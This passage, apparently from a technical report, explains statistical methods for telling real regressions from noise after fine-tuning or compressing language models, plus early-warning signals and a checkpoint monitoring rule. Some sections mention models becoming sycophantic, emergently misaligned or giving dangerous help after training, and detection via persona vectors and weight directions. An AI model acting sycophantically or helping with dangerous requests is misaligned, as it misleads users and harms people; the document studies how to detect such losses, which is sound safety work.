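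A question is a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse is true. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses these terms for updates to image classifiers. The net change is positive flips minus negative flips, and churn is their sum. The same counts work on any axis where each item is a pass or a fail. On a safety test, for example, a negative flip is a dangerous request that the old version refused and the new one helps with. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to robustness against attacks.

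Negative flips alone don't show that a model got worse. Yan and colleagues describe two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different results on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would turn 5.2% of the results from right to wrong without changing accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of model and task, and found that median churn was about five times the median net change. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairings, but 128 of those still contained flips.

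Even an unchanged model produces some flips. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same 25,282 questions at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model's answers fully repeatable. Rounding errors still flipped 1.3% of the results, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Running the old version twice is an easy way to find this background rate.

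### The paired test

Suppose a developer tests a model on 500 questions before and after fine-tuning, and finds 30 negative and 20 positive flips. The net change is −10 questions, or −2 points. McNemar's test asks how often chance would produce such an imbalance if each flip were equally likely to go either way. With b negative and c positive flips,

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 10/√50 ≈ 1.41,

which gives a p-value of about 0.16. An exact version of the test, which treats the flips as coin tosses, gives 0.20 and is safer when there are few flips. The 450 questions that didn't flip have no effect on z, but they do affect the size of the change in accuracy and its standard error,

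√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

where n is the number of questions. Here the standard error is 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.8 to +0.8 points. If the developer had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as independent, the standard error at 70% accuracy would have been 2.9 points, about twice as large.

With 2,000 questions and the same rates of flipping, there would be 120 negative and 80 positive flips. The fall would still be 2 points, but z would be 2.83, p about 0.005 and the interval −3.4 to −0.6 points. This would be good evidence that the new version is worse on questions of this kind.

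A loss found by comparing only two finished models isn't evidence that the same training would do the same damage again. In one experiment, Singh compressed four models by two methods, five times each, changing only the sample of text used to calibrate the compression. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, the sample determined which method performed better. A developer therefore needs several training runs before blaming a training method for a loss.

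### Showing that a loss is small

The result with 500 questions is not statistically significant, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant loss", but the data are compatible with a fall of more than 4 points. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains that a smaller medical trial is more likely to give a non-significant result, even when the treatments differ just as much. A developer could likewise hide most losses by asking very few questions.

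In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and assumes that the new version's loss is at least that large unless the data rule it out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this test for comparing predictive models. The new model passes if the lower confidence bound on the change is above minus the margin. At the 5% level, this bound is 1.645 standard errors below the observed change. It is −4.3 points for the 500 questions and −3.2 for the 2,000, so neither sample rules out a loss of 3 points or more. The table adds three larger invented samples.

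| Questions | Negative flips | Positive flips | 95% interval (points) | Verdict with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 20 | −4.8 to +0.8 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 120 | 80 | −3.4 to −0.6 | Real loss, possibly larger than the margin |
| 5,000 | 300 | 200 | −2.9 to −1.1 | Real loss, but smaller than the margin |
| 5,000 | 250 | 250 | −0.9 to +0.9 | Any loss is smaller than the margin |
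| 5,000 | 400 | 100 | −6.9 to −5.1 | Real loss, larger than the margin |

A regression is reliable if the score falls by more than both sampling noise and a stated minimum. If the minimum is 3 points, only the last row clearly qualifies. The third row is a real loss that the developer had decided in advance to accept.

An equivalence test rules out gains as well as losses larger than the margin. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) planned to test for an improvement on science questions and for equivalence on history, arts and geography. This combination suits the study of generalisation collapse. For most off-target axes, however, non-inferiority is enough, since an unexpected gain does no harm.

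The number of questions needed depends on churn. If there is no true change, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of passing with about

n = 6.18 × churn/margin²

questions, where churn and margin are fractions. With churn of 10% and a margin of 3 points, that is about 690 questions. If the new version is really 2 points worse, only 1 point separates it from the margin, and the number rises to about 6,200.

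For a 2-point margin and the churn typical after compression, Singh calculates that a test needs 2,164 questions on MMLU, 1,184 on GSM8K and 749 on the harder GPQA, because compression flips fewer GPQA results. These sizes give an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test. Singh presents them as sizes for an equivalence test, but that requires passing two one-sided tests, each of which fails 20% of the time at these sizes, so the chance of passing both is only 60%. Fine-tuning may cause more churn than compression, so developers should measure churn on their own models.

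### Setting the margin

Medical researchers have used non-inferiority trials for much longer, yet Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, still describe them as often poorly reported and misunderstood. Researchers also don't agree on how to set the margin, according to *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*. The US drug regulator's draft guidance, as *Through the looking glass* explains it, distinguishes the existing treatment's whole benefit over a placebo from the largest acceptable loss of that benefit. The same distinction applies to safety training. If that training raised refusals of dangerous requests from 40% to 95%, a margin of 55 points would accept a model that had lost the entire benefit, so the margin has to be a small part of those 55 points.

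For a capability, the developer can base the margin on what users would notice and how much the gain on the target axis matters. Losing 2 points on trivia may be acceptable if mathematics improves by 10.

The same margin is much harder to justify for safety. If the old version gives harmful help in response to 0.1% of dangerous requests, a 3-point margin would allow 3.1%, which is 31 times as many. A better way to set the margin is to decide how many additional harmful answers would be tolerable in a month and divide by the number of dangerous requests expected in that month. The resulting margin may be too small to test. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent tests with no failures. A developer who can't run that many should call the result inconclusive rather than widen the margin to let the model pass. Refusals of harmless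 requests need a margin too, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything.

The developer should set the margin in advance, as with any threshold for failure. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests compressed code models against a 3-point margin on 542 tasks, and states that the margin was set after the data were collected. Two of the adjusted p-values were 0.051, so a slightly wider margin would have turned two failures into passes. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a margin declared in advance.

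Small losses can also add up. If each of ten releases is allowed to lose up to 3 points against its predecessor, the tenth could be 30 points worse than the model the developer started with. The developer can catch this by also comparing every release with one fixed older model.

### Models that answer differently each time

Most chat models choose their words partly at random, so one answer per question mixes a model's ability with luck. Asking each question several times reduces the luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference between two models' average scores as

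(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n,

where K is the number of answers per question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary, and ω² how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. More answers shrink only the σ² terms.

Suppose each model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Then each σ² is 1/6 and ω² is 1/12. The table shows roughly how many questions an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the 5% significance level.

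| Answers per question | Questions needed | Total answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,630 | 3,630 |
| 2 | 2,180 | 4,360 |
| 4 | 1,450 | 5,800 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 10,200 |
| Unlimited | 730 | – |

New questions are therefore a better use of money than repeated answers, as long as more questions exist. With a fixed benchmark, repetition is the only option. (Miller gives 969 questions for the case without random variation, but he takes ω² as 1/9, which doesn't follow from his assumptions.)

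Lowering the temperature to zero tests the model at a setting that users may not have, and it can also add noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At temperature zero, each rate becomes either 0% or 100%, which triples the variance between questions.

With repeated answers, an evaluator can also identify which questions changed. A permutation null then shows how many changes the whole procedure would find by chance. To build one, the evaluator pools both versions' answers to each question, randomly reassigns them to the two versions and reruns the analysis, repeating this many times. Xu and Wu did this 1,000 times for each of their nine GPT comparisons, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

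The shuffling has to mix the two versions' answers to each question. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two Llama and two Qwen models 2,000 questions ten times each. Between the Qwen versions, 306 questions became reliably better and 254 reliably worse. The 95th percentile for losses in the shuffled data was 299, so Cacioli concluded that chance could have produced the 254 losses. But he describes his shuffles as "block-level", and 299 is also the result of keeping all 560 changes and choosing the direction of each at random. A test like that can show whether gains outnumber losses, but not whether the changes are real. At least half of the 560 questions shifted by nine or more answers out of ten, which is very unlikely to be noise, so many of the losses were probably real.

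Cacioli's Llama results have the opposite weakness. He counted a shift of two answers in ten as reliable, using one standard error for every question. On more than half of the questions, both versions were always right or always wrong, which made that standard error small. On a question that an unchanged model gets right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time. Testing each question separately, as Xu and Wu did with Fisher's exact test, avoids this problem.

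### Questions that belong together

Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all of them wrong, so five such questions contain less information than five unrelated ones. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each passage as the independent unit. On DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 for a model's score, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent.

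For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose the 2,000 questions in the earlier example came in groups of five, and the changes within a group had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would triple. The interval, which was −3.4 to −0.6, would widen to about −4.4 to +0.4, so the loss would no longer be significant.

### Testing many axes

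If an evaluator tests 20 independent axes at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction brings this below 5% by requiring a p-value under 0.05/20, or 0.0025, on each axis, but the evaluator will then miss more real losses. With 2,000 questions and 10% churn, a test at the 5% level would detect a true 2-point fall about 81% of the time, but only about 42% of the time after the correction.

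Controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged axes, is less strict than Bonferroni. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the evaluator ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/20, and flags that axis and every axis ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the procedure flags four axes, whereas Bonferroni would flag one. The procedure suits screening, where the developer will investigate each flagged axis further.

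A false discovery rate is easy to confuse with a false-alarm rate. Cacioli writes in the abstract that scoring one answer per question falsely flagged 25% of unchanged questions. But 25% is the false discovery rate, because 83 of the 329 flagged questions had not reliably changed. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of unchanged questions that were flagged, was only about 5%.

Combining all axes into one test avoids multiple comparisons but can hide a collapse. Pooling the flips lets gains on the target cancel out losses elsewhere, just as in a mean. Kübler and colleagues offer a "max drop" test that suits the problem better. It takes the axis with the most significant fall, then simulates how significant the worst fall would be if every flip on every axis were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled p-value was 0.21 but the max-drop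 p-value was 0.014. Kübler and colleagues tested many versions, though, so this result could itself be due to chance.

If a release must pass non-inferiority tests on all 20 axes, no correction is needed to guard against approving a bad model, because a model with an unacceptable loss on any axis has at most a 5% chance of passing that axis's test. But a model with no losses will often fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test independently, it has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2.5 times as many questions per axis. *evalci* (2026), a software library, implements paired and clustered comparisons and corrections for multiple tests.

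### Finding the cause

Once the loss is clearly larger than noise, the evaluator can look for its cause, starting with faults in the software that runs the model. Kübler and colleagues saw the score of a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama fall from 57.2% to 17.7%, but a spot check with other serving software showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug. The table lists further checks, roughly in order of the effort they take.

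| Check | If this happens | If the opposite happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the saved answers with tolerant parsing | The loss disappears: the format changed, which matters only to users who need that format | The loss remains: the content of the answers probably changed |
| Read the flipped answers | They are incoherent: the model can no longer answer this kind of request normally, and a harm or quality score means little | They are coherent but wrong: its knowledge, reasoning or willingness changed |
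| Score both versions with another judge | The judges disagree: the loss depends on one judge's bias or definition | They agree: a scoring error is less likely, unless both judges share it |
| Vary the prompt for both versions | Only some prompts show the loss: the model still has the ability but shows it less readily | Every prompt shows it: the loss is broader |
| Collect more questions and answers | The estimate shrinks towards zero: the fall was mostly noise | It stays put as the interval narrows: the fall is real |
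| Retrain briefly on related examples | The ability returns quickly: it was probably hidden | It returns slowly or not at all: it was probably lost |

Answer parsing can affect a score more than a change to the model does. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical outputs. This result comes from a single small model, but the difference was larger than any effect of compression in the study.

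The evaluator should read a random sample of both negative and positive flips without knowing which version wrote which answer. Someone who reads only the negative flips will correct scoring errors only in the new version's favour, and may dismiss a real loss. Reading the answers is also the most reliable way to spot the single-letter replies that made some fine-tuned models look dangerous.

A judge needs testing as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) cites earlier work in which automatic metrics understated the harm from compression, relative to judgements by people and models. The paper checks that its own measurements show no average difference between two samples that should be equally good, and that they do show a difference when a model version has a known loss. Both checks would work for any judge.

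Changing the prompt can cause as many flips as changing the model. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) left two models unchanged and had another model rewrite their prompts. The rewrites flipped between 6.4% and 34.7% of test results. On one legal test of 49 questions, 8 answers became right and 9 became wrong. An evaluator who searches for a prompt that restores the new version's score should confirm the improvement on fresh questions. When the rewriting changed a prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the questions used to choose it and 5.2 on new ones.

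Collecting more answers can also show that a model still succeeds occasionally, but a single success is weak evidence. Random guessing among four options gives at least one correct answer in ten attempts 94% of the time, so the success rate has to be clearly above chance.

Brief retraining takes the most resources. It also needs the most care, because the model may learn the ability again rather than recover it. For separate facts, the evaluator can test on questions left out of the retraining, as Zheng and colleagues did. For a general skill such as refusing dangerous requests, the evaluator can give the same short training to a model that never had the skill. If that model learns just as quickly, the recovery is only weak evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept the skill.

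## Signals that warn of a loss before it is complete

A developer who tests a model only at the end of training may find a loss too late to avoid it easily. An early-warning signal is a quantity that is available before or during training and predicts a later loss on an off-target axis. The simplest is the score on a small test run at every checkpoint. Other signals come from the model's outputs, its internal activations, its weights or the training data. Some of these need no test questions, but they measure the loss indirectly, so a developer needs evidence that they predict it.

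### Small tests and changed outputs

A small test measures generalisation directly, so a developer knows what a fall in the score means. But it can warn of a loss only once the loss has begun, and it can't show whether the loss will last, since some models' scores fall and then recover.

A developer can measure a fine-tuned model's divergence from the baseline without correct answers or a judge. The developer samples answers from the fine-tuned model, computes each answer's log-probability under both the fine-tuned and original models, and averages the difference to estimate the KL divergence between them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting to this divergence measured on the new task, for which the developer already has prompts. If the relationship holds for a given model, a sharp rise in divergence is a reason to test the off-target axes sooner.

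Divergence doesn't depend on whether the answers got better or worse. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. The divergence is 0.37 whether training raises this to 90% or lowers it to 10%. The signal works better for gross failures. In the *ECHO* case, the model came to put 89% of its probability on one obscure text fragment. If the original model had given that fragment a probability of one in a million, the divergence at that position would be about 12.

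Measured divergence also depends on the choice of prompts, because a model can stay close to the original on mathematics problems and still answer requests for advice very differently. A developer could measure divergence on a few hundred ordinary prompts for each off-target axis, then test the axes with the largest divergence first.

### Directions and shapes in the activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in these activations that correspond to character traits. According to their summary, the main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The method is automated and needs only a description of the trait.

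The basic idea is to subtract the model's average activations when it doesn't show the trait from its average when it does. Let v be the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the average activation on a fixed set of prompts. The shift along the persona vector is then

shift = (h_after − h_before) · v.

With only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8), a change of (3, 4) gives a shift of 5, while a change of (4, −3) gives a shift of 0. Both changes have length 5, but only the first moves the model towards the trait.

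A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues found that personality changes after fine-tuning, both intended and unintended, correlated strongly with shifts along these vectors. Adding a vector to a model's activations also produced the corresponding behaviour, which is evidence that the direction has a causal effect. But a correlation measured after fine-tuning doesn't show how early the shift appears. Developers also have to think of a trait beforehand to monitor it this way. A sycophancy vector might have helped with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI's staff had already discussed that risk, but it wouldn't reveal a loss of coding ability.

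Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried to predict how well image classifiers would handle unfamiliar classes, using only in-distribution images. They treated the activations just before the last layer as a point for each image, so that the images of each class form a cloud. Three properties of the clouds determine how easy they are to separate:

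N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

P is the number of classes, D the effective dimension of the clouds and R their effective radius. The utility Ψ runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds too much. N is the number of dimensions at which a random projection leaves the clouds separable half the time, so a lower N means they are easier to separate. For two classes with R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, halving D from 10 to 5 lowers N from 11.1 to 5.6.

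A low effective dimension therefore helps with the classes the network trained on, but Chou and colleagues found that it hurts with new ones. They suggest that the network has kept too few features beyond those it needed for the original classes. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 with various settings, then froze each network and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, depending on the architecture. For the original classes, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.76.

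They then applied the finding to 20 public architectures, each with an older and a newer set of weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. The table lists accuracy in per cent for three of the architectures, with the older weights first.

| Architecture | Effective dimension | ImageNet | Car models | Aircraft models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
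| RegNet_X (1.6GF) | 11.35 → 9.19 | 77.0 → 79.7 | 54.0 → 40.5 | 40.4 → 23.0 |
| WideResNet (50_2) | 9.19 → 10.59 | 78.5 → 81.6 | 42.3 → 47.5 | 27.6 → 28.0 |
| ViT (H_14) | 9.89 → 8.32 | 85.7 → 88.6 | 85.5 → 88.9 | 46.9 → 55.2 |

The results in the RegNet row look like a generalisation collapse, which the fall in dimension correctly predicted. The prediction failed for ViT, a large vision transformer.

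When dimension and utility both favoured one set of weights, Chou and colleagues predicted that it would do better on each of nine other datasets. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%, compared with 37% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy. Always choosing the older weights would have done nearly as well, with 85 correct, because the two markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. The difference of 7 comes entirely from WideResNet, the only architecture for which the markers favoured the newer weights. The correlations on CIFAR are therefore better evidence for the markers than the 73%.

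The markers also don't cover every kind of shift, since ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor for CIFAR-10 images with added noise or other corruption. Untrained networks have a high effective dimension and generalise badly, so comparing effective dimension makes sense only between trained networks with similar accuracy. Chou and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### Anti-grokking and the spectrum of the weights

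Signals computed from a model's weights need no data, so they are useful to anyone who downloads a model without its training history. In a study of anti-grokking, Prakash and Martin tested two such signals that Martin and other colleagues had proposed earlier. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data perfectly, and anti-grokking is the fall in test accuracy that can follow.

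In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network with 200 units in each hidden layer on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps, then fell to about 50% by ten million. They later found a similar fall in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, where test accuracy averaged 97% during grokking and 68% during anti-grokking. The later paper's abstract describes a collapse to chance in both networks, but the digit network's accuracy of about 50% is well above chance, which is 10% for ten digits.

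The first signal, α, measures how quickly the density of a layer's largest eigenvalues falls as the eigenvalues increase. For a weight matrix W with N rows, Prakash and Martin compute the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N. In the upper tail, their density falls roughly as λ^(−α). When λ doubles, the density falls to a quarter if α is 2, but only to about half if α is 1.1. A low α means that a few directions in the layer are much stronger than the rest. According to the theory they use, an α of 2 is ideal and anything lower indicates overfitting.

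In the digit network, α averaged 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at peak test accuracy and 1.1 after that accuracy fell. In the transformer, α instead rose above 2 as accuracy fell. Prakash and Martin attribute the difference to the transformer having overfitted in every phase. A developer with a new model wouldn't know in advance which pattern to expect.

It is also unclear whether α drops below 2 before, during or after the fall in accuracy. In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that the drop directly preceded and coincided with the fall. In February 2026, they wrote that it came just after, but they still called α an early warning.

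The second signal, the correlation trap, seems more consistent. Prakash and Martin shuffle the entries of a weight matrix at random, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and compute the eigenvalues again. If the entries are independent and not too extreme, random matrix theory predicts that almost all eigenvalues will lie below

λ₊ = σ² (1 + √(M/N))²,

where σ² is the variance of the entries and M the number of columns. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue clearly above this limit. For a square matrix, the limit is 4σ².

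Shuffling keeps the same set of numbers, so a trap must come from unusual values, not their positions. In a 200 × 200 layer, for example, an average weight of 0.2σ instead of zero would produce an eigenvalue of about 10σ², as would a single entry of 40σ.

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) also tested a GPT-2-style transformer that learned to combine pairs of invented facts. In all three networks, traps were absent or rare until test accuracy began to fall, and then multiplied. By the end of training, the digit network had an average of 7.5 traps in its first layer and 1 in its second. With weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, the averages were 2 and 1, and accuracy fell much less.

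A network has high training accuracy and low test accuracy both before grokking and during anti-grokking, but the traps appeared only during anti-grokking, so they distinguish the two. Several older measures, including the overall size of the weights and the share of inactive units, didn't clearly separate them.

It is less clear that traps cause the fall in test accuracy. To find the important traps, Prakash and Martin replace a trap with a random vector and measure how much the model's outputs change on random inputs. They call a trap "harmful" if replacing it either raises or lowers test accuracy, so "influential" would be a better word. In most cases, replacing a trap either reduced accuracy further or had little effect, so removing traps isn't a reliable repair.

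These experiments differ greatly from the usual training of large language models. Ten million steps on 1,000 images in batches of 200 amount to two million passes through the data, while Ren and colleagues made eight passes when they trained on long reasoning. Each small network also has only one task, so the experiments don't show whether traps warn of damage to a second ability.

Prakash and Martin found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI, and many layers with α below 2. The models may have overfitted in ways that ordinary tests miss, or the signals may give false alarms in large models. The trap counts can't show which explanation is right without a measured loss to compare them with, and Prakash and Martin accept that the counts don't establish harm.

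### Direction and distance of the weight update

A developer who still has the original model can examine the update, which is the new weights minus the old ones. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, then subtract one set of weight changes from the other to get a direction for the trait. They compared an "evil" direction made this way with updates from datasets that cause emergent misalignment and from control datasets. They report that the cosine similarity between the direction and each update identified which updates came from the harmful datasets, except in a few odd cases. This worked without any example of a misaligned answer.

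In a model with 7 billion parameters, two random directions have a cosine of around 0.00001, so a cosine of 0.01 is far beyond chance. The controls are still essential, because two fine-tuning runs could share a direction simply by teaching the model to answer in a similar format. Fierro and Roger call their evidence preliminary and question how useful a single, possibly unreliable number can be in practice. They compared updates from completed fine-tuning runs. A developer could make the same comparison at every checkpoint, but would need to test whether the cosine rises before the behaviour changes.

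Many developers instead track parameter drift, the straight-line distance between the new weights and the old ones. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, reports that models with similar drift can lose very different amounts of general ability, and calls this the "drift paradox". The linear example about small weight changes gives a theoretical reason to expect this, since the shorter of its two updates damaged the second output while the longer one left it unchanged.

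The same paper describes "trajectory lock-in". Under fixed training conditions, performance on the narrow task and general ability moved together along one curve, and many methods for stabilising training only changed how fast the model moved along it. If one method preserves more general ability after 100 steps but has also taught the model less, it may just be slower, so a fair comparison uses models with equal performance on the narrow task. According to the paper, leaving the curve required the updates to turn towards directions in which the loss has lower curvature. The paper also proposes a harm signal based on curvature that developers can compute during training.

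Gradients can also show whether training is stable. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech language models, computes an effective dimension from five sampled gradients. The value is near 1 if one direction dominates and near 5 if the gradients spread evenly over five directions. It rose quickly and stayed close to 5 in successful runs, but stayed low for long periods or kept fluctuating in failed ones. This signal concerns the failure of the run itself, and a model can lose its tendency to refuse dangerous requests even when training proceeds smoothly.

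### Predictions before training

A warning would take the least compute if it came before any training. Persona vectors can provide one, since Chen and colleagues also used them to flag whole datasets and single examples likely to cause unwanted personality changes. A developer could do something similar by running the training answers through the original model and checking whether its activations lie further along the sycophancy vector than they do for its own answers to the same prompts. This might catch harmful examples that look harmless to a person. It is less likely to help when the damage doesn't come from a trait in the data, as when models trained on single-letter answers began to answer open questions with letters.

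A developer can also compute either gradient conflict or the overlap in Awasthi and colleagues' theorem before training. The developer needs to recompute either measure as training proceeds because of the curvature effect that Springer and colleagues describe.

A short trial run gives more information. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, analyse how long such a trial should be. They divide the expected squared error of the best possible prediction into a part that no trial can remove and a part that shrinks as the trial gets longer,

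error = L + K / c^r,

where c is the length of the trial and r is how quickly it reveals the outcome. If each additional unit of training costs p, in the same units as the error, the best length is

c* = (rK/p)^(1/(r + 1)).

For example, suppose c is measured in hundreds of steps, with K = 100, r = 1 and p = 4. The best trial is then 500 steps long. Another 100 steps would reduce the error by less than the penalty for running them.

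Luo and colleagues sort tasks into three groups. The outcome of training on sentiment classification is predictable almost immediately, so a trial adds little. Mathematics problems and complex coding need longer trials because the early steps are less informative. When labels are very noisy, even a long trial doesn't help much. They estimated these patterns from 1,500 runs for each task and trial length.

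Luo and colleagues define L as the uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the complete training run, most of which should come from scoring noise. They attribute L partly to a mismatch between the data and the model, but this is doubtful because a mismatch could make the final score predictably low without making it more uncertain.

The more important limitation for generalisation collapse is that the experiments cover only the final score on the task being trained. They also measure how much outcomes vary between runs, not how often a prediction is wrong. The framework could also apply to changes on an off-target axis, but a developer would have to re-estimate K, L and r for that axis. A trial long enough to predict mathematics accuracy may be too short to predict a loss of safety, especially if the loss begins only after the model has learned the task.

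### How to score a warning signal

Judging a warning signal takes three scores. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the point where the loss passes the developer's limit. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of collapsing runs that trigger none. All three are necessary because an alarm that always sounds at the first step has a long lead time and no misses, but is useless because it also sounds in every healthy run.

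The developer should set the alarm threshold on some runs and score it on others, preferably with different models and datasets. Holding back some checkpoints from the same runs isn't enough, because neighbouring checkpoints are so similar. Suppose a signal gives these invented results on 40 new runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs with a collapse | 8 | 2 |
| 30 runs without a collapse | 6 | 24 |

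The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 20%, and 8 of the 14 alarms are correct. With only ten collapses, the true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common collapse is. If only 2% of a developer's runs collapse, about one in 13 alarms from the same signal would be correct. That rate may still be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a further test.

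None of the results above includes all three scores on new runs. The table shows what they contribute to each.

| Signal | Evidence on timing | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral exponent α | Before or during the fall in the 2025 account, just after it in the 2026 one | Moved in opposite directions in two networks |
| Correlation traps | Appeared as test accuracy began to fall | Few or none before the fall; many in two large models with no measured loss |
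| Effective dimension and utility | Compared finished classifiers | 92 of 126 predictions right on public models |
| Misalignment direction | Compared completed updates | Separated harmful from control data, with a few exceptions |
| Persona vectors | Flagged data before training; shifts measured after fine-tuning | Strong correlation between shift and behaviour |
| Gradient dimension | Differed early between successful and failed runs | Concerned failed runs, not off-target losses |
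| Short trial runs | Uncertainty at several trial lengths | Spread of outcomes, not prediction errors |

Chou and colleagues come closest to a test on new cases, because they found their markers in one set of networks and applied them to another. But the markers only help a developer choose between two finished models, not decide when to stop training.

A new signal should also improve on a small test, such as 200 questions at every checkpoint. If the test gives the same warning at the same time, a complex measurement of the weights is worth having only when it takes less compute or when no suitable questions exist.

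### A monitoring rule

Given this evidence, a developer should base decisions on tests and use the other signals to choose when to run more of them. The following rule is an example for a fine-tuning run with 20 checkpoints, assuming that 10% of results flip between the baseline and each checkpoint.

| Element | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Axes | The target and six off-target axes, including harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and open questions |
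| Spacing | Ten checkpoints in the first fifth of training and ten in the rest |
| Quick test | The same 200 questions per axis at every checkpoint, compared with the baseline |
| Alarm | A fall of at least 5 points on any off-target axis |
| Confirming test | 2,000 new questions on that axis, for both the baseline and the checkpoint |
| Confirmed loss | The 95% lower bound on the fall is above 3 points |
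| Action | Chosen for each axis before training starts |

The early checkpoints are close together because some losses come quickly. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, for example, was already less truthful after 3 of its 40 steps. The developer compares each checkpoint with the baseline, not with the previous checkpoint, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed. During pre-training, mode-hopping can make any single checkpoint unrepresentative, so the developer should average several neighbouring checkpoints to get the baseline.

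With 200 questions, the standard error of a measured change is about 2.2 points. A true fall of 8 points would trigger the alarm about 92% of the time, but a true fall of 5 points would do so only about half the time. Even if nothing has changed, the 120 off-target tests in the run would produce 1 or 2 false alarms on average. The confirming test removes nearly all of these because its standard error is only 0.7 points. It would confirm a true fall of 5 points about 88% of the time.

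The quick tests on the off-target axes need 24,000 answers from the checkpoints, a tenth of what running the larger test every time would need. Some axes need different numbers. For example, a 5-point alarm is far too lenient for dangerous help, which a model should almost never give, so the developer might investigate every new harmful answer on that axis.

An alarm from another signal, such as a jump in divergence or a shift along a persona vector, should trigger the confirming test immediately. Scheduled tests should go ahead even without an alarm. Luo and colleagues similarly recommend using their predictions to support decisions rather than to accept or reject runs automatically.

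After a confirmed loss of safety, the developer should pause the run and return to the last checkpoint that passed the safety tests. If that checkpoint has learned enough of the target task, the developer may be able to stop training there. Otherwise the developer has to change the data or the training method, because repeating the run will probably cause the same loss of safety.

After a confirmed loss of capability, the developer can continue training for a number of steps set in advance to see whether the ability recovers. Without a limit, the developer may keep waiting for a recovery that never comes. The chosen checkpoint should then pass a full evaluation on reserved axes and new questions.
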